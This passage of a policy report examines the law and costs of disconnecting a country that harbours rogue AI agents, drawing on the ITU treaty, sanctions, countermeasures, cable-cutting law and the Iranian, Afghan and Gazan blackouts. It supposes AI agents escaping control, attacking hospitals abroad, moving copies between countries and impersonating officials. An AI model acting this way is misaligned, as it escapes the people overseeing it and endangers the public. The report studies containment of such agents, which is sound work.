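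The haven could object that Article 38 also obliges the coalition's members to keep their links open, and that Article 33 recognises the public's right to use the international service. The coalition could answer that Article 35 is an express exception to both. The haven might do better to argue that the treaty provides for suspending a service, and that a cut with no planned end looks more like abolishing it. Article 40 also gives absolute priority to messages about the safety of life, which a complete cut would stop.

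None of these arguments would be settled quickly. Article 56 sends disputes to negotiation or arbitration, and settlement is compulsory only among states that have joined a separate protocol. The ITU's members are also not moving towards creating a power to disconnect anyone. At their 2026 conference they agreed to strengthen undersea, land and satellite networks, but the closing announcement did not resolve questions about the ITU's role in internet governance, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

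### Iran's complaint about Starlink

A dispute over Starlink satellite dishes shows how little the ITU can do when a member ignores it. Since March 2023 its Radio Regulations Board, which rules on how states apply the treaty on radio frequencies, has been considering Iran's complaint about terminals operating in the country without permission. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* sets out the Board's decisions. The treaty requires a satellite company to have authorisation from the country where its terminals transmit. Norway is responsible for Starlink's main satellite filings, and the United States is named as an associated administration.

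Norway argued that its operator, Starlink, could not practicably check whether each of its terminals worldwide had been taken into a country that had not authorised the service. The Board replied in November 2025 that Starlink had just located and disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area. This presumably referred to the action against Myanmar's scam centres. In March 2026 the Board found that Norway was not complying with the rules. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate.

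Iran wanted the Board to suspend Starlink's rights to its frequencies. The Board concluded that it had no authority to do so, and repeated this at its next meeting, which began in late June. By then, according to the ITU's record of that meeting, neither Norway nor the United States was replying. The Board will report the problem to a world radio conference in 2027. In October Iran summoned Norway's envoy to complain, according to *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The Board's documents confirm the substance of the dispute.

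A coalition would be in a weaker legal position than Iran, because Iran was asking for control over transmitters on its own soil. A haven's government could license any dishes it wanted, and the rules that Norway broke would then favor the haven. If the satellite operator were Chinese, the coalition would have no grounds for a complaint. It could only order its own operators to stop serving the haven.

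### Orders to carriers, and the usual exemptions

Governments have more direct power over companies in their own territory. Section 706 of the American Communications Act lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Britain's Communications Act of 2003 lets a minister have a provider's service suspended or restricted to protect public safety or national security. Carriers could challenge such orders in court, and an American court might ask whether AI agents that no government controls can count as a threat of war.

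Sanctions can reach further. A government can forbid its own companies to deal with the haven's carriers, and can threaten to shut foreign companies out of its banking system if they do. Such threats against foreign companies, called secondary sanctions, are the closest a coalition comes to having authority over a carrier in a neutral country. They are also the most disputed kind of sanction, because many governments deny that one state may regulate trade between two others. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A neutral country could pass a similar law to protect carriers that served the haven.

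Sanctions have usually been written to keep people online. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, does not let the president prohibit personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The US Treasury has added wider exemptions for particular countries. General License 25, issued in April 2022, permits telecoms transactions involving Russia and the export of certain services, software and equipment for internet communication. General License D-2, issued that September during the protests in Iran, expanded the software and services that companies may provide to Iranians. The EU's sanctions on Russia also make exceptions for telecoms services.

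These exemptions are a policy choice, and the Treasury could withdraw a licence in a day. Congress would have to vote to change the act itself, unless the Security Council had ordered the cut, in which case the 1945 law would apply. Lawyers could argue that an AI agent's messages are not personal communications, but a ban on serving a carrier would also stop the millions of messages on its cables that clearly are.

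When the G7 exempted internet infrastructure from its sanctions on Russia in 2022, it was targeting the government and still wanted to be able to reach Russian citizens. That reasoning would carry less weight with rogue AI, because the country's internet connection would be the danger. Private bodies would still be free to refuse to help. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and the address registry RIPE NCC both refused when Ukraine asked them to act against Russia.

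### Countermeasures against a state that lets harm continue

Because Article 35 already permits a state to suspend its own service, a coalition would need further justification only for steps that would otherwise be illegal. These might include breaking a treaty that guarantees the haven transit, or hacking into the haven's gateway to null-route traffic there. International law allows a state to take some otherwise illegal steps, called countermeasures, to make a state that has violated its obligations comply with them. The standard statement of the rules is the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

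The first requirement is a wrongful act by the haven. The agents' attacks would not count by themselves, since no state controls the agents. The coalition would have to rely on the duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. It held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning.

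This duty depends on what the state knows and what it can reasonably do. A government that received good evidence about the agents and refused to act would probably breach it. A government that tried and failed might not, in which case countermeasures against it would be unlawful. Routing tables may not show whether a government is unwilling or unable to act.

Governments also disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks. UN experts listed it in 2015 among voluntary norms for state behaviour online. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to make it a specific binding rule for such behaviour, but other governments, including France, already treat it as law.

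Suppose the haven has clearly breached the duty and its agents are attacking hospitals in country P. P could then take countermeasures, within limits:

- It must first call on the haven to stop the agents.
- It must normally announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it can skip this step in an emergency.
- The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
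- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They must end once the haven complies.

Making a demand to the haven first could defeat the purpose, since it would warn any agents with access to the haven government's systems. A router filter meets the reversibility test much better than a severed cable. Proportionality would be harder to satisfy if P cut off ten million people because of agents in one data centre, although a large enough attack might justify the cutoff.

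A countermeasure also excuses P's conduct only towards the haven. If P's null-routing cuts off a third country that reaches the internet through the haven, P has no defence against that country's complaint.

International law also does not settle whether P's allies may join in if the agents have not harmed them. The 2001 articles deliberately leave this open. In 2019, Estonia said that states not directly injured may take countermeasures in support of one that is, and France rejected this view the same year. A coalition could partly avoid the problem if the agents had attacked all its members, because each could then respond for itself.

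If the haven is unable to act against the agents, a coalition might plead necessity instead. This defence doesn't require any wrongdoing by the haven, but the step must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states affected. The haven would argue that its connection to the world is an essential interest. It could also argue that cutting this connection fails the "only way" requirement if the agents keep running afterwards.

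### Cutting cables in peace and in war

In peacetime, a state's authority to cut a cable depends largely on where the cut is made. A state is sovereign over its land and the sea within 12 nautical miles of its coast, so it can generally order landing stations there to close, though the owners may demand compensation. Sending a ship to cut a cable in the non-cooperating country's coastal waters would violate that country's sovereignty.

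On the high seas, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives all states the freedom to lay cables (Articles 87 and 112). Article 113 requires each state to make it a crime for its ships or people to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. The convention does not expressly prohibit a government from cutting a cable, but a government that did so would interfere with a freedom belonging to every state that used the cable, including neutral states and perhaps its own partners.

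States have more legal freedom to cut cables in wartime. The first treaty to protect undersea cables, signed in Paris in 1884, explicitly preserves the freedom of action of states at war. In 1898 the US Navy cut a British company's cables at Manila during the war with Spain, and in 1923 a British-American tribunal rejected the company's claim for compensation. Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations gives neutrals only limited protection. It forbids seizing or destroying cables between occupied and neutral territory except in absolute necessity, and requires the occupier to restore them and pay compensation when peace is made.

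Britain made its 1914 cuts under these rules. Today's law of war also requires an attacker to attack only military targets and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A cable that carries an enemy's military traffic may be a lawful target, but most cables carry far more civilian traffic than military. It is an open question whether a line used by rogue AI agents with no army behind them could count as a military target.

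Governments are still arguing about who pays for such damage. According to Press TV's *Iran hails ITU resolution on wartime damage to telecommunications infrastructure* (2026), the ITU's members adopted a resolution proposed by Iran on wartime damage to civilian telecoms in late 2026. An Iranian minister quoted there called it key to the country's efforts to obtain compensation.

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so a coalition can't acquire wartime rights just by declaring war. Article 42 lets the Council authorise force, including a blockade, if measures under Article 41 would be inadequate, but any of the five permanent members can veto it. Self-defence requires an armed attack. A cyberattack by AI agents that killed many people might qualify, and the United States and some other governments hold that they may then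 use force in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop the attackers. Many states reject that doctrine. A coalition that relied on it would also have to explain why it was cutting the country's cables instead of striking the data centre where the agents were running.

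## What does disconnection cost the people who live there?

Most estimates put the direct cost of Iran's 2026 blackouts at between $20 million and $40 million a day, or up to about 4% of national output. In Afghanistan, health workers blamed a two-day blackout in 2025 for the deaths of nine children. Most of the reported deaths followed from the loss of local phone service, so an imposed disconnection, which would cut only foreign links, might do less harm per day than the Afghan blackout did.

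| Case | Links abroad | Networks at home |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, January 2026 | Almost all down | Internet and phones badly disrupted |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Almost all down | Mostly working, with serious outages in March |
| Afghanistan, 29 September to 1 October 2025 | Down | Internet and mobile phones down |
| Gaza, June 2025 | Down | Mobile networks barely working |
| Moscow, March 2026 | Working on fixed lines | Mobile internet down |

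Iran's second blackout comes closest to what a coalition would cause, but even there the two kinds of harm are hard to separate. Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) describes failures in mid-March at domestic messaging apps and the ride-hailing app Snapp. The online systems of two banks, Melli and Sepah, stayed down for over a week, and people in Tehran queued at cash machines that had run out of notes. State-approved media blamed hardware changes at the banks, while another outlet suggested that Bank Melli had shut down its servers to avoid a cyberattack. Neither explanation involves the loss of foreign connections. The messaging apps may have struggled partly because so many people had switched to them from foreign ones.

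### How much income did Iran lose?

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a shutdown is to assume that the whole digital economy stops. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) uses this formula:

digital share of GDP × GDP per day = cost per day

4% × $1,016 million = about $41 million

The GDP figure comes from the International Monetary Fund and the 4% from a deputy communications minister. The second blackout lasted about 88 days, which would put its cost at about $3.6 billion, or 1% of a year's output.

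In January, Iran's communications ministry estimated that disconnection cost the country 5 trillion tomans a day, which is $38 million at the official exchange rate and $32 million at the market rate. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and total losses, including indirect ones, at $70–80 million.

Other estimates vary much more. In January, an industry body reported direct losses of over $20 million a day (Şanlı, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily*). bne IntelliNews calculated losses of $50–60 million a day from macroeconomic data (*Iran's internet shutdown inflicts $60mn daily economic losses*, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells repeats a figure of $119 million without giving its source.

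Even one official's estimate differs between reports. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* quotes Abbas Ashtiani, of an Iranian computer industry guild, putting the cost of the second blackout at $10–15 million a day. bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) reports his figure as $30–35 million. Both articles give a total of around $1 billion, or about $20 million a day, which falls between the two ranges.

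ASL19's formula overstates the loss in one way, because some digital businesses kept running on Iran's domestic network and customers could postpone some purchases. But it leaves out every business outside the digital sector, and it assigns the same cost to every day, although a shop that can survive one week without customers may not survive twelve weeks. ASL19 also quotes the head of an advertising company, who estimated that more than 90% of online publishers had lost at least 70% of their revenue.

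Businesses' own accounts show that the losses fell unevenly. Sato (2026), the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, reports in *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that small and medium-sized firms that depended on online platforms lost up to 80–90% of their revenue in January. An online worker told DW that getting connected helped little while customers were still offline. Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*. Many of those who ran or worked in such businesses were women, and Kaviani argues in *Žene snose najveći teret blokade interneta u Iranu* that women bore the heaviest burden.

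The war also makes the blackout's effect hard to isolate. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) notes that inflation, strikes on key industries and an American blockade of Iran's ports were damaging the economy at the same time.

### Moscow's mobile blackouts

Losing a domestic network can be very expensive in a highly digital economy like Russia's. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that mobile shutdowns cost Moscow 4.8 billion roubles ($60 million) a day at their peak, more than most estimates for the whole of Iran. The cost later fell to about 1 billion roubles a day because the outages were intermittent. Some people adapted, while others closed their businesses or left.

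The card failures mattered because cashless payments made up 88% of Russian retail turnover in 2025, according to Odessa Journal. Parcel counters that lost their connection could not hand over orders. One Moscow woman told The Moscow Times that she could order a taxi on her home Wi-Fi but spent half an hour walking around looking for the driver.

A coalition that cut only Russia's foreign links would probably avoid most of this harm, since a shop in Moscow could still reach a bank in Moscow as long as no essential part of the payment system was abroad.

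### What fails when only the foreign links are gone?

Many ordinary business tools run on foreign servers. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* lists Slack, Google Meet and the project-tracking program Jira among the tools that Iranian shutdowns have often blocked. Measures against VPNs and encrypted web connections can also disrupt company email, payment systems and login codes, so staff could be locked out of their firm's own computers even when the machines still work.

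Iran had spent almost 20 years building a domestic network to limit service failures during a disconnection. A haven that kept its hospital records or payroll on a foreign cloud would lose access to them on the first day, and companies would have to rebuild these services at home without foreign software or support. Russia had also prepared for years, but domestic services still failed in its 2024 regional test.

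Education suffers even if schools stay open and domestic apps work. *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps* (Heidarkhani, 2026) describes lessons disrupted by slow service and users worried about surveillance. In Afghanistan, where the Taliban ban girls from school after the sixth grade, the blackout stopped the online classes that are the only education left to many women and girls.

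### Afghanistan's 48 hours

The Taliban government shut down Afghanistan's internet and mobile phone service at 5 pm on 29 September 2025. Connectivity fell below 1% of normal levels, according to The New Arab's *UN calls for Taliban to restore internet as Afghanistan goes dark*. In 2012, Renesys had judged from its census that the government in Kabul could not switch off all the country's connections.

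The UN mission in Afghanistan interviewed 111 people in 32 of the country's 34 provinces for *Out of reach* (UNAMA, 2025). A nurse in Laghman province said a pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited for hours because the hospital's ambulance had broken down and staff could not phone for another, and her baby died. In Zabul, a health worker said three children had died because the hospital could not contact relatives to bring blood. A doctor in Badghis said five malnourished children had died on the first night of the disconnection, when an understaffed hospital could not call in more doctors.

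These accounts show how a blackout can kill, but we can't calculate a death rate from them. UNAMA did not compare the deaths with those in a normal two-day period, and some of the children might have died anyway. Local phone service would probably have helped in all three hospitals, so cutting only the foreign links might not have had the same result.

Other harm came from losing contact with the outside world. An X-ray machine in Mazar-e-Sharif stayed broken because the technician who supported it was in Pakistan. One man's wife waited for treatment while he waited for relatives in Iran to send money. All flights from Kabul airport were cancelled on 30 September, and some of the stranded passengers had been travelling abroad for medical care.

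Trade and aid slowed as well. Nearly 800 lorries were stuck at one crossing on the Iranian border, some with medical supplies or perishable food, according to bne IntelliNews' *Afghanistan grinds to a halt as Taliban cuts off internet* (2025). Almost all banks closed. Aid workers helping people expelled from Pakistan could not use their biometric registration system and ran out of cash to distribute, so the border camps became overcrowded. An aid organisation told UNAMA that at least two elderly people had died because of delays at the Torkham crossing.

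### Ambulances and warnings in Gaza

People in Gaza needed an outside army's permission to repair their communications. The whole territory had lost its internet by 12 June 2025, when damage cut the last fibre route to the centre and south. The Palestinian news agency WAFA's *Complete communications blackout in Gaza after Israeli strike on fiber network* (2025) attributes the damage to a direct Israeli strike, while the UN's aid coordination office attributed it to heavy military activity. The Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *Gaza Crisis Update* (2025) reports that repair teams restored some service on 14 June after gaining access, but another cable was cut three days later.

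During the outage, the Palestine Red Crescent, which runs ambulances in Gaza, had severe difficulty contacting its teams and coordinating with other aid groups. Relief work stopped across much of the territory, according to UN News' *Humanitarians must be able to deliver aid in Gaza, UN agencies insist* (2025). The Israeli military posted a map of danger areas on social media while Gaza had no internet, the United Nations (2025) noted. A coalition that disconnected a haven could have the same problem if it later needed to warn civilians about a strike on a data centre.

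Gaza's emergency services were also working amid bombardment and with barely any mobile service, so a border cut alone would disrupt ambulances less than this case suggests. Gaza is better evidence that repairs and relief can depend on an outside government's permission.

### Missing relatives and hidden killings

During Iran's second blackout, the authorities blocked incoming international calls, so families abroad could not phone their relatives. Iranians could still call out, but an hour of talk time cost about 1.8 million tomans, roughly $12 at January's market rate. Estimates of the average monthly salary range from $200 to $300. Sahebi (2026) argues in *The Internet Returned. Normalcy Did Not* that the psychological damage continued after access came back.

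In January, the blackout also helped to hide mass killing in Iran. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) says that violence and deaths rose markedly shortly after the blackout began. An official body later announced 3,117 deaths, while a human rights organisation that the mission considers credible estimated over 7,000. The mission says it cannot give a precise number, partly because of the blackout and Iran's refusal to admit investigators.

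An imposed disconnection could similarly help a violent government hide its abuses, and that government could blame foreigners for the outage. If domestic phones worked, people could still warn one another and look for missing relatives, but they would find it much harder to send evidence abroad. The harm from the disconnection itself would also be hard to document, as *Afghanistan: Internet Shutdowns Imperil Rights* points out, because researchers cannot reach the people affected.

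### Who stays connected?

The people who ordered Iran's blackout suffered less from it than most Iranians. ASL19's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) describes an American interviewer asking the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, why he had open internet access when ordinary Iranians did not. A gigabyte of data on the black market cost up to $20, or 7–10% of average monthly pay.

People could lose these privileges. On 13 March the government reportedly restricted the unfiltered SIM cards that oil ministry staff used for transactions, and some favoured businesspeople, artists and athletes lost access too. Ordinary users had little influence over such decisions. Chatham House's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) suggests that unequal access may let the government withhold service from the public for longer.

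A haven's government could decide who used any remaining satellite dish or exempted line. Ministers might keep their connections while shopkeepers lost customers, so the government would be under less pressure to give up the agents. Wealthier people could also travel to get a connection, as some Afghan business owners did when they went to the border to buy Iranian SIM cards.

### Could a grave enough threat justify this?

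The argument for accepting these harms is that rogue AI agents might do far greater harm elsewhere. If they were about to disable hospitals in several countries, stopping them could justify a few weeks of lost income in the haven. Governments have used similar reasoning to restrict whole populations during epidemics, including people who were not infected.

The comparison is imperfect because a quarantine usually protects some people inside the restricted area too, whereas a border cut would confine the haven's population with the agents. The agents could still attack domestic hospitals and banks, and foreign experts would find it harder to help.

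Critics would first ask whether the cut was necessary. Disconnecting everyone would fail this test if pressure on the haven's government, or blocking one data centre's traffic, would contain the agents just as well. It would also fail if the agents still had a usable satellite link.

Whether a cut is proportionate depends partly on the harm it would actually prevent, which may be much smaller than the harm the agents threaten. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people abroad and a cut has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives saved. If copies of the agents have probably left the country already and the chance is only one in a hundred, the expected benefit falls to 100. A coalition would have to weigh that benefit against deaths from delayed care, lost livelihoods and any violence that the disconnection made easier. *When Protests Become a Health Crisis*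 argues that states' duties to protect health systems limit how they may lawfully design sanctions, and the same reasoning could apply to a disconnection.

The longer a disconnection lasts, the more it costs, while its benefit may shrink. By ASL19's formula, two days would cost Iran about $81 million, and 88 days would cost $3.6 billion. After several months, foreign hospitals should have repaired most of the flaws that the agents were exploiting. Critics would therefore want a fixed end date and require a new decision and new evidence to extend it. Motlagh (2026) questions whether even wartime shutdowns can be legitimate.

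### What aid agencies ask for

Humanitarian and rights organisations have mostly asked governments to restore service for everyone. Human Rights Watch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Violates Rights, Escalates Risks to Civilians* (2026) also calls on other countries to support internet access for Iranian civilians, whereas a coalition disconnecting a country would be cutting off civilians' access.

During the blackout in Afghanistan, the UN made a narrower request, asking the Taliban for a waiver for "critical connectivity" with aid teams, according to UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025). The UN's aid coordinator there warned that medical services, supply chains and vaccinations would suffer.

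A coalition that wanted relief work to continue would have to exempt aid agencies' own messages and also keep some bank and border-system connections open. The agencies in Afghanistan relied on banks to pay staff and buy fuel, and on border systems to bring people and supplies through.

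## Would imposed disconnection divide the internet or provoke retaliation?

An imposed disconnection would divide the internet directly, because the haven's networks and the rest could no longer reach each other. Further divisions are much less certain. In 2022 Ukraine asked for measures to restrict Russia's internet access, but the organisations it asked refused, so the measures' effects remain unknown. Retaliation is even harder to predict, though a haven and its allies would have several easy ways to do it.

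### Three kinds of division

Specialists call a divided internet "fragmented". *Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) distinguishes technical, governmental and commercial fragmentation. The table omits the commercial kind and splits the technical kind in two, because a disconnection would affect the two parts differently.

| Level | Example | Effect of an imposed disconnection |
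|---|---|---|
| Networks that cannot reach each other | Packets from the haven never arrive abroad | Direct, for as long as the cut holds |
| Incompatible naming or routing systems | One name or address leads to different machines in different countries | Not automatic, but the haven would have a reason to build its own system |
| Differing national rules | A service is legal in one country and blocked in the next | Indirect, if other governments pass laws to protect themselves |

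The second kind of split would be the hardest to undo. If the haven used an exact copy of the world's list of top-level domains during the cut, its names would still match everyone else's when it reconnected. But if a registry had given the haven's addresses to somebody else in the meantime, two networks would be using the same addresses. Campbell and Gahnberg point out that the internet has no protocol for two unrelated networks to share addresses on that scale.

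### Ukraine's request and the two refusals

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), wrote to ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. He asked it to:

- revoke Russia's top-level domains, .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily;
- help revoke the certificates that let browsers connect securely to sites under those domains;
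- shut down the DNS root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

Fedorov said he would also ask the address registry RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses. He argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the invasion's crimes possible, and that these measures would lead people to look for reliable information under other domains.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, told Ukraine that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. For national domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised people in the country concerned. Marby wrote that acting on another country's request would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system.

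RIPE NCC (2022) answered on 10 March that it had no mandate to withdraw the addresses and could not do so unilaterally under its members' policies and Dutch law. It added that removing the records would probably have little immediate effect on Russian traffic, but would make it harder for other networks to identify where traffic came from and decide what to block. A coalition would have the same problem, because it would need accurate registry records to list the haven's networks.

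Fragkouli quotes a 2014 resolution in which RIPE NCC's board had already said that political disputes should not affect the means of communication. But RIPE NCC has to obey EU sanctions, and breaking them can carry up to six years in prison under Dutch law. Its *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) lists 25 confirmed cases in which it has frozen a holder's registration, though not the use of the addresses. So while the 2022 refusal is good evidence of how the registry treats a foreign government's request, it is weak evidence of what the registry would do if European law ordered it to go further.

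### How much damage would the measures have done?

ICANN was asked to remove Russia's domains and shut down the root servers in Russia. Campbell and Gahnberg expected that removing the domains would eventually stop Russian names from working, though a company that also had a .com address could still be found there. They expected that shutting down the servers would only slow some lookups, because other copies of the root servers exist and any operator can run its own.

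They were more worried about side effects. Network operators might switch off security checks to keep services running, and people who got used to clicking past browser warnings would be easier to defraud. They also warned that governments could reverse the measures, but the precedent might remain.

These predictions are based on the Internet Society's own list of what the internet needs, and the two refusals meant that nobody could test them. Many of the predicted harms would come from altering shared naming and address records. A coalition that left those records alone and told carriers to drop the haven's traffic would avoid most of that damage. However, the Internet Society's *Quick Analysis* (2022) concludes that the internet is also harmed when carriers refuse to carry a country's traffic, because this disrupts routing beyond that country.

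### The proposal for narrower sanctions

On the day RIPE NCC replied, a group of engineers, officials and politicians published *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022). The signatories included three members of the European Parliament and one board member each from ICANN and RIPE NCC. They agreed that disconnecting a whole population was disproportionate, partly because it would leave people with only their own government's account of the war. But they thought military and propaganda agencies could be legitimate targets.

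Under one proposal, a small group drawn from the internet community would decide by consensus which addresses and domain names to put on voluntary block-lists. Bill Woodcock, who runs the internet infrastructure non-profit Packet Clearing House, expected the lists to be empty 99% of the time (*The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, 2022).

The group also said that removing Russia's domains could divide the naming system, because a country that lost its domain would probably set up a rival root and other countries might follow. It rejected using routing certificates against selected Russian networks as well. It judged this method precise and quick to reverse, but not worth the risk that operators would stop checking certificates.

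One engineer on the North American network operators' mailing list asked "who will we censor and ostracize next?", but added that he would probably close the few services he provided to Russian users. Bill Woodcock replied that dozens of block-lists for spam and malware already existed without any of them becoming a central authority. Buckridge and Hinojosa, in *Are Internet Sanctions a Good Idea?*, feared that if private groups imposed political sanctions, governments would respond by restricting network operators' choice of whom to connect to. Buckridge worked for RIPE NCC and Hinojosa for its Asia-Pacific counterpart, so both had an interest in keeping politics out of the registries. Knodel (2022), in *Censorship*, told Woodcock that the debate itself showed a lack of consensus.

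The plan then became less ambitious. The original proposal had left the choice of targets to the internet community. By the time Woodcock spoke at the DEF CON security conference later that year, the Internet Sanctions Project aimed to give providers machine-readable lists of people and organisations that governments had already sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. In 2024, Kristoff and colleagues reported no evidence that networks had widely adopted the proposal.

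A coalition could use such a list to block one data centre in the haven instead of the whole country. This would harm far fewer people and set a narrower precedent. But rogue agents could move to unlisted addresses more easily than a propaganda channel, which needs its audience to be able to find it.

### Did the events of 2022 change Russia's plans?

Russia had passed its sovereign internet law three years before Ukraine's request and had already begun testing the system. Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* reports that in February 2026 the communications regulator tested restricting YouTube by deleting it from the national DNS. This is a documented case of the second kind of division, since the same name worked abroad but not on the Russian system, though Russia caused it itself.

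Russian rules that took effect in March 2026 let a committee of the digital ministry, the regulator and the FSB security service decide when to take control of national traffic. One member of parliament denied any plan to leave the global internet, while another said Russia would disconnect completely, but only temporarily, if outsiders interfered in the September 2026 elections.

The carriers' exit and Ukraine's request may have made these plans easier to defend at home. But the war gave Russia other reasons to tighten control, and officials have mostly cited drones and cyberattacks. Techdirt's *Another Step Towards The Russian Splinternet* argued in 2022 that Russia seemed perfectly happy to see foreign companies leave. If so, outside pressure probably helped advance a policy Russia already had.

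### Would other disconnections follow?

Little evidence suggests that other countries began to separate their networks because of the events of 2022. Iran was already building its domestic network in 2012, and the US campaign against Chinese carriers had begun by 2021, when the United States revoked China Telecom's licence. Digital Watch's *Main Session* reports that speakers at a 2024 session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum described the technical layer as largely unfragmented, though they saw alternative naming systems as an emerging risk. EU Cyber Direct's *Internet fragmentation* argues that Europe is adding to fragmentation through its domestic regulation.

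But Ukraine's request failed, so its small effect is weak evidence of what a successful disconnection would do. The EU's ban on Russian media is a better test because governments did adopt it. Kristoff and colleagues report that the EU banned RT and Sputnik in March 2022 and added three more broadcasters in June. This supports the fear that governments will extend a measure once they have it, though the new targets were of the same kind and were added during the same war.

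Governments already shut down their own internet without a foreign example, as Egypt did in 2011 and Iran in 2019, but nobody has yet deliberately cut off another country. A coalition that did so would set a precedent. A powerful state in a dispute with a small neighbour could claim that rogue AI was running there and cite the coalition's action as justification. Other governments could more easily reject the claim if the coalition had published its evidence and let outsiders examine it.

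### Retaliation and rival suppliers

A haven could retaliate without any special technology. If neighbouring countries' traffic crossed its territory, it could stop carrying it, as Russia could do to Central Asia and Mongolia. It could also drag an anchor over a coalition member's cable and claim it was an accident. The haven's allies could order their own carriers to refuse the coalition's traffic, since they would have the same right to suspend telecoms service that the coalition would rely on. Eneken Tikk, writing in the same collection as Buckridge and Hinojosa, notes that international law calls unfriendly but lawful acts "retorsion".

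Germany attacked British cable stations within five weeks of losing its own cables in 1914. The two countries were already at war, so Germany might have attacked the stations anyway. A peacetime disconnection could be more dangerous in one respect, because a government that suddenly lost its foreign links might think an invasion was starting.

Clear warnings would reduce that risk. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that governments enforcing a ban on superintelligent AI should make clear beforehand that they would use military force, as a last resort, against countries that reject it, so that nobody miscalculates. A coalition could publish its general policy years in advance but tell the haven's government about a particular cut only as it began, to avoid tipping off the agents.

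Other countries might offer the haven a connection, as Russia's TransTeleCom did for North Korea. The supplier's government would gain influence there, and the coalition would be less able to observe the traffic. Private companies can also act ahead of sanctions. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reports that the hosting company Stark Industries pre-empted the sanctions the EU imposed on it in May 2025 for enabling Russian cyber operations.

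### Keeping a way to negotiate

A coalition would have to keep talking to the haven's government to get it to shut down the agents, but disconnection could damage both diplomatic and technical contacts. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CENTR, an association of European domain registries, suspended Russia's membership, and delegates walked out at a UN telecoms conference, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Making sense of the Internet*. Some Russian delegates had to take part from their hotel rooms. Similar exclusions could cut the coalition off from engineers it would later need for inspections and reconnection.

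Diplomats can manage with very little bandwidth. They could meet in a third country or send letters by courier. A telephone line would be quicker, but an AI agent might imitate a minister's voice, so the two sides would want to agree on a way to confirm important messages in person.

The public's reaction would also affect the negotiations. Krebs on Security quotes Sergey Vovnenko, a convicted Ukrainian cybercriminal, who hoped that Russians cut off from the internet might rebel against Putin. The defence scholar Mika Kerttunen argued that indiscriminate measures would instead rally Russians behind the Kremlin. Neither prediction has been tested, because Russia stayed online.

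### What if the coalition picks the wrong country?

Agents might attack through hacked machines in an innocent country to misdirect a coalition. If the coalition then disconnected that country, it would harm the people there while the agents continued elsewhere.

Even with fairly good evidence, governments would make mistakes if they disconnected countries often. If each identification had a 90% chance of being right, there would be a 41% chance that five disconnections cut off at least one innocent country (1 − 0.9⁵).

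Errors arise easily when organizations enforce sanctions lists. By July 2026, RIPE NCC had received 2,172 alerts about possible sanctions matches and cleared 2,021 of them, mostly as false positives. It treats a potential match as sanctioned until staff have checked it, which is tolerable when the penalty is a delay in acquiring IP addresses. Dutch internet providers trying to enforce the EU's media ban blocked services with little connection to Russian propaganda, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires*. Their trade association had combined other countries' lists because the Dutch government would not supply one.

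A coalition could reduce the risk by asking the suspected haven for access to the machines before disconnecting the country. An innocent government would have good reason to agree. Refusal would raise suspicion but not prove guilt, since many governments would be reluctant to let foreign investigators into their data centres.

### When should a disconnection end?

Supporters can answer the worry about precedent by proposing that disconnection be rare, open to review and tied to a published end condition. The 2022 proposal for narrower sanctions included a similar principle, that a sanction should be judged against goals set beforehand.

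"When the agents are gone" would be a poor condition for reconnecting the country, because outsiders could not verify it. A better condition would list steps the country's government could take, such as switching off named data centres, preserving their disks and letting inspectors examine them. A government that was willing but unable to act could meet the condition by accepting foreign help.

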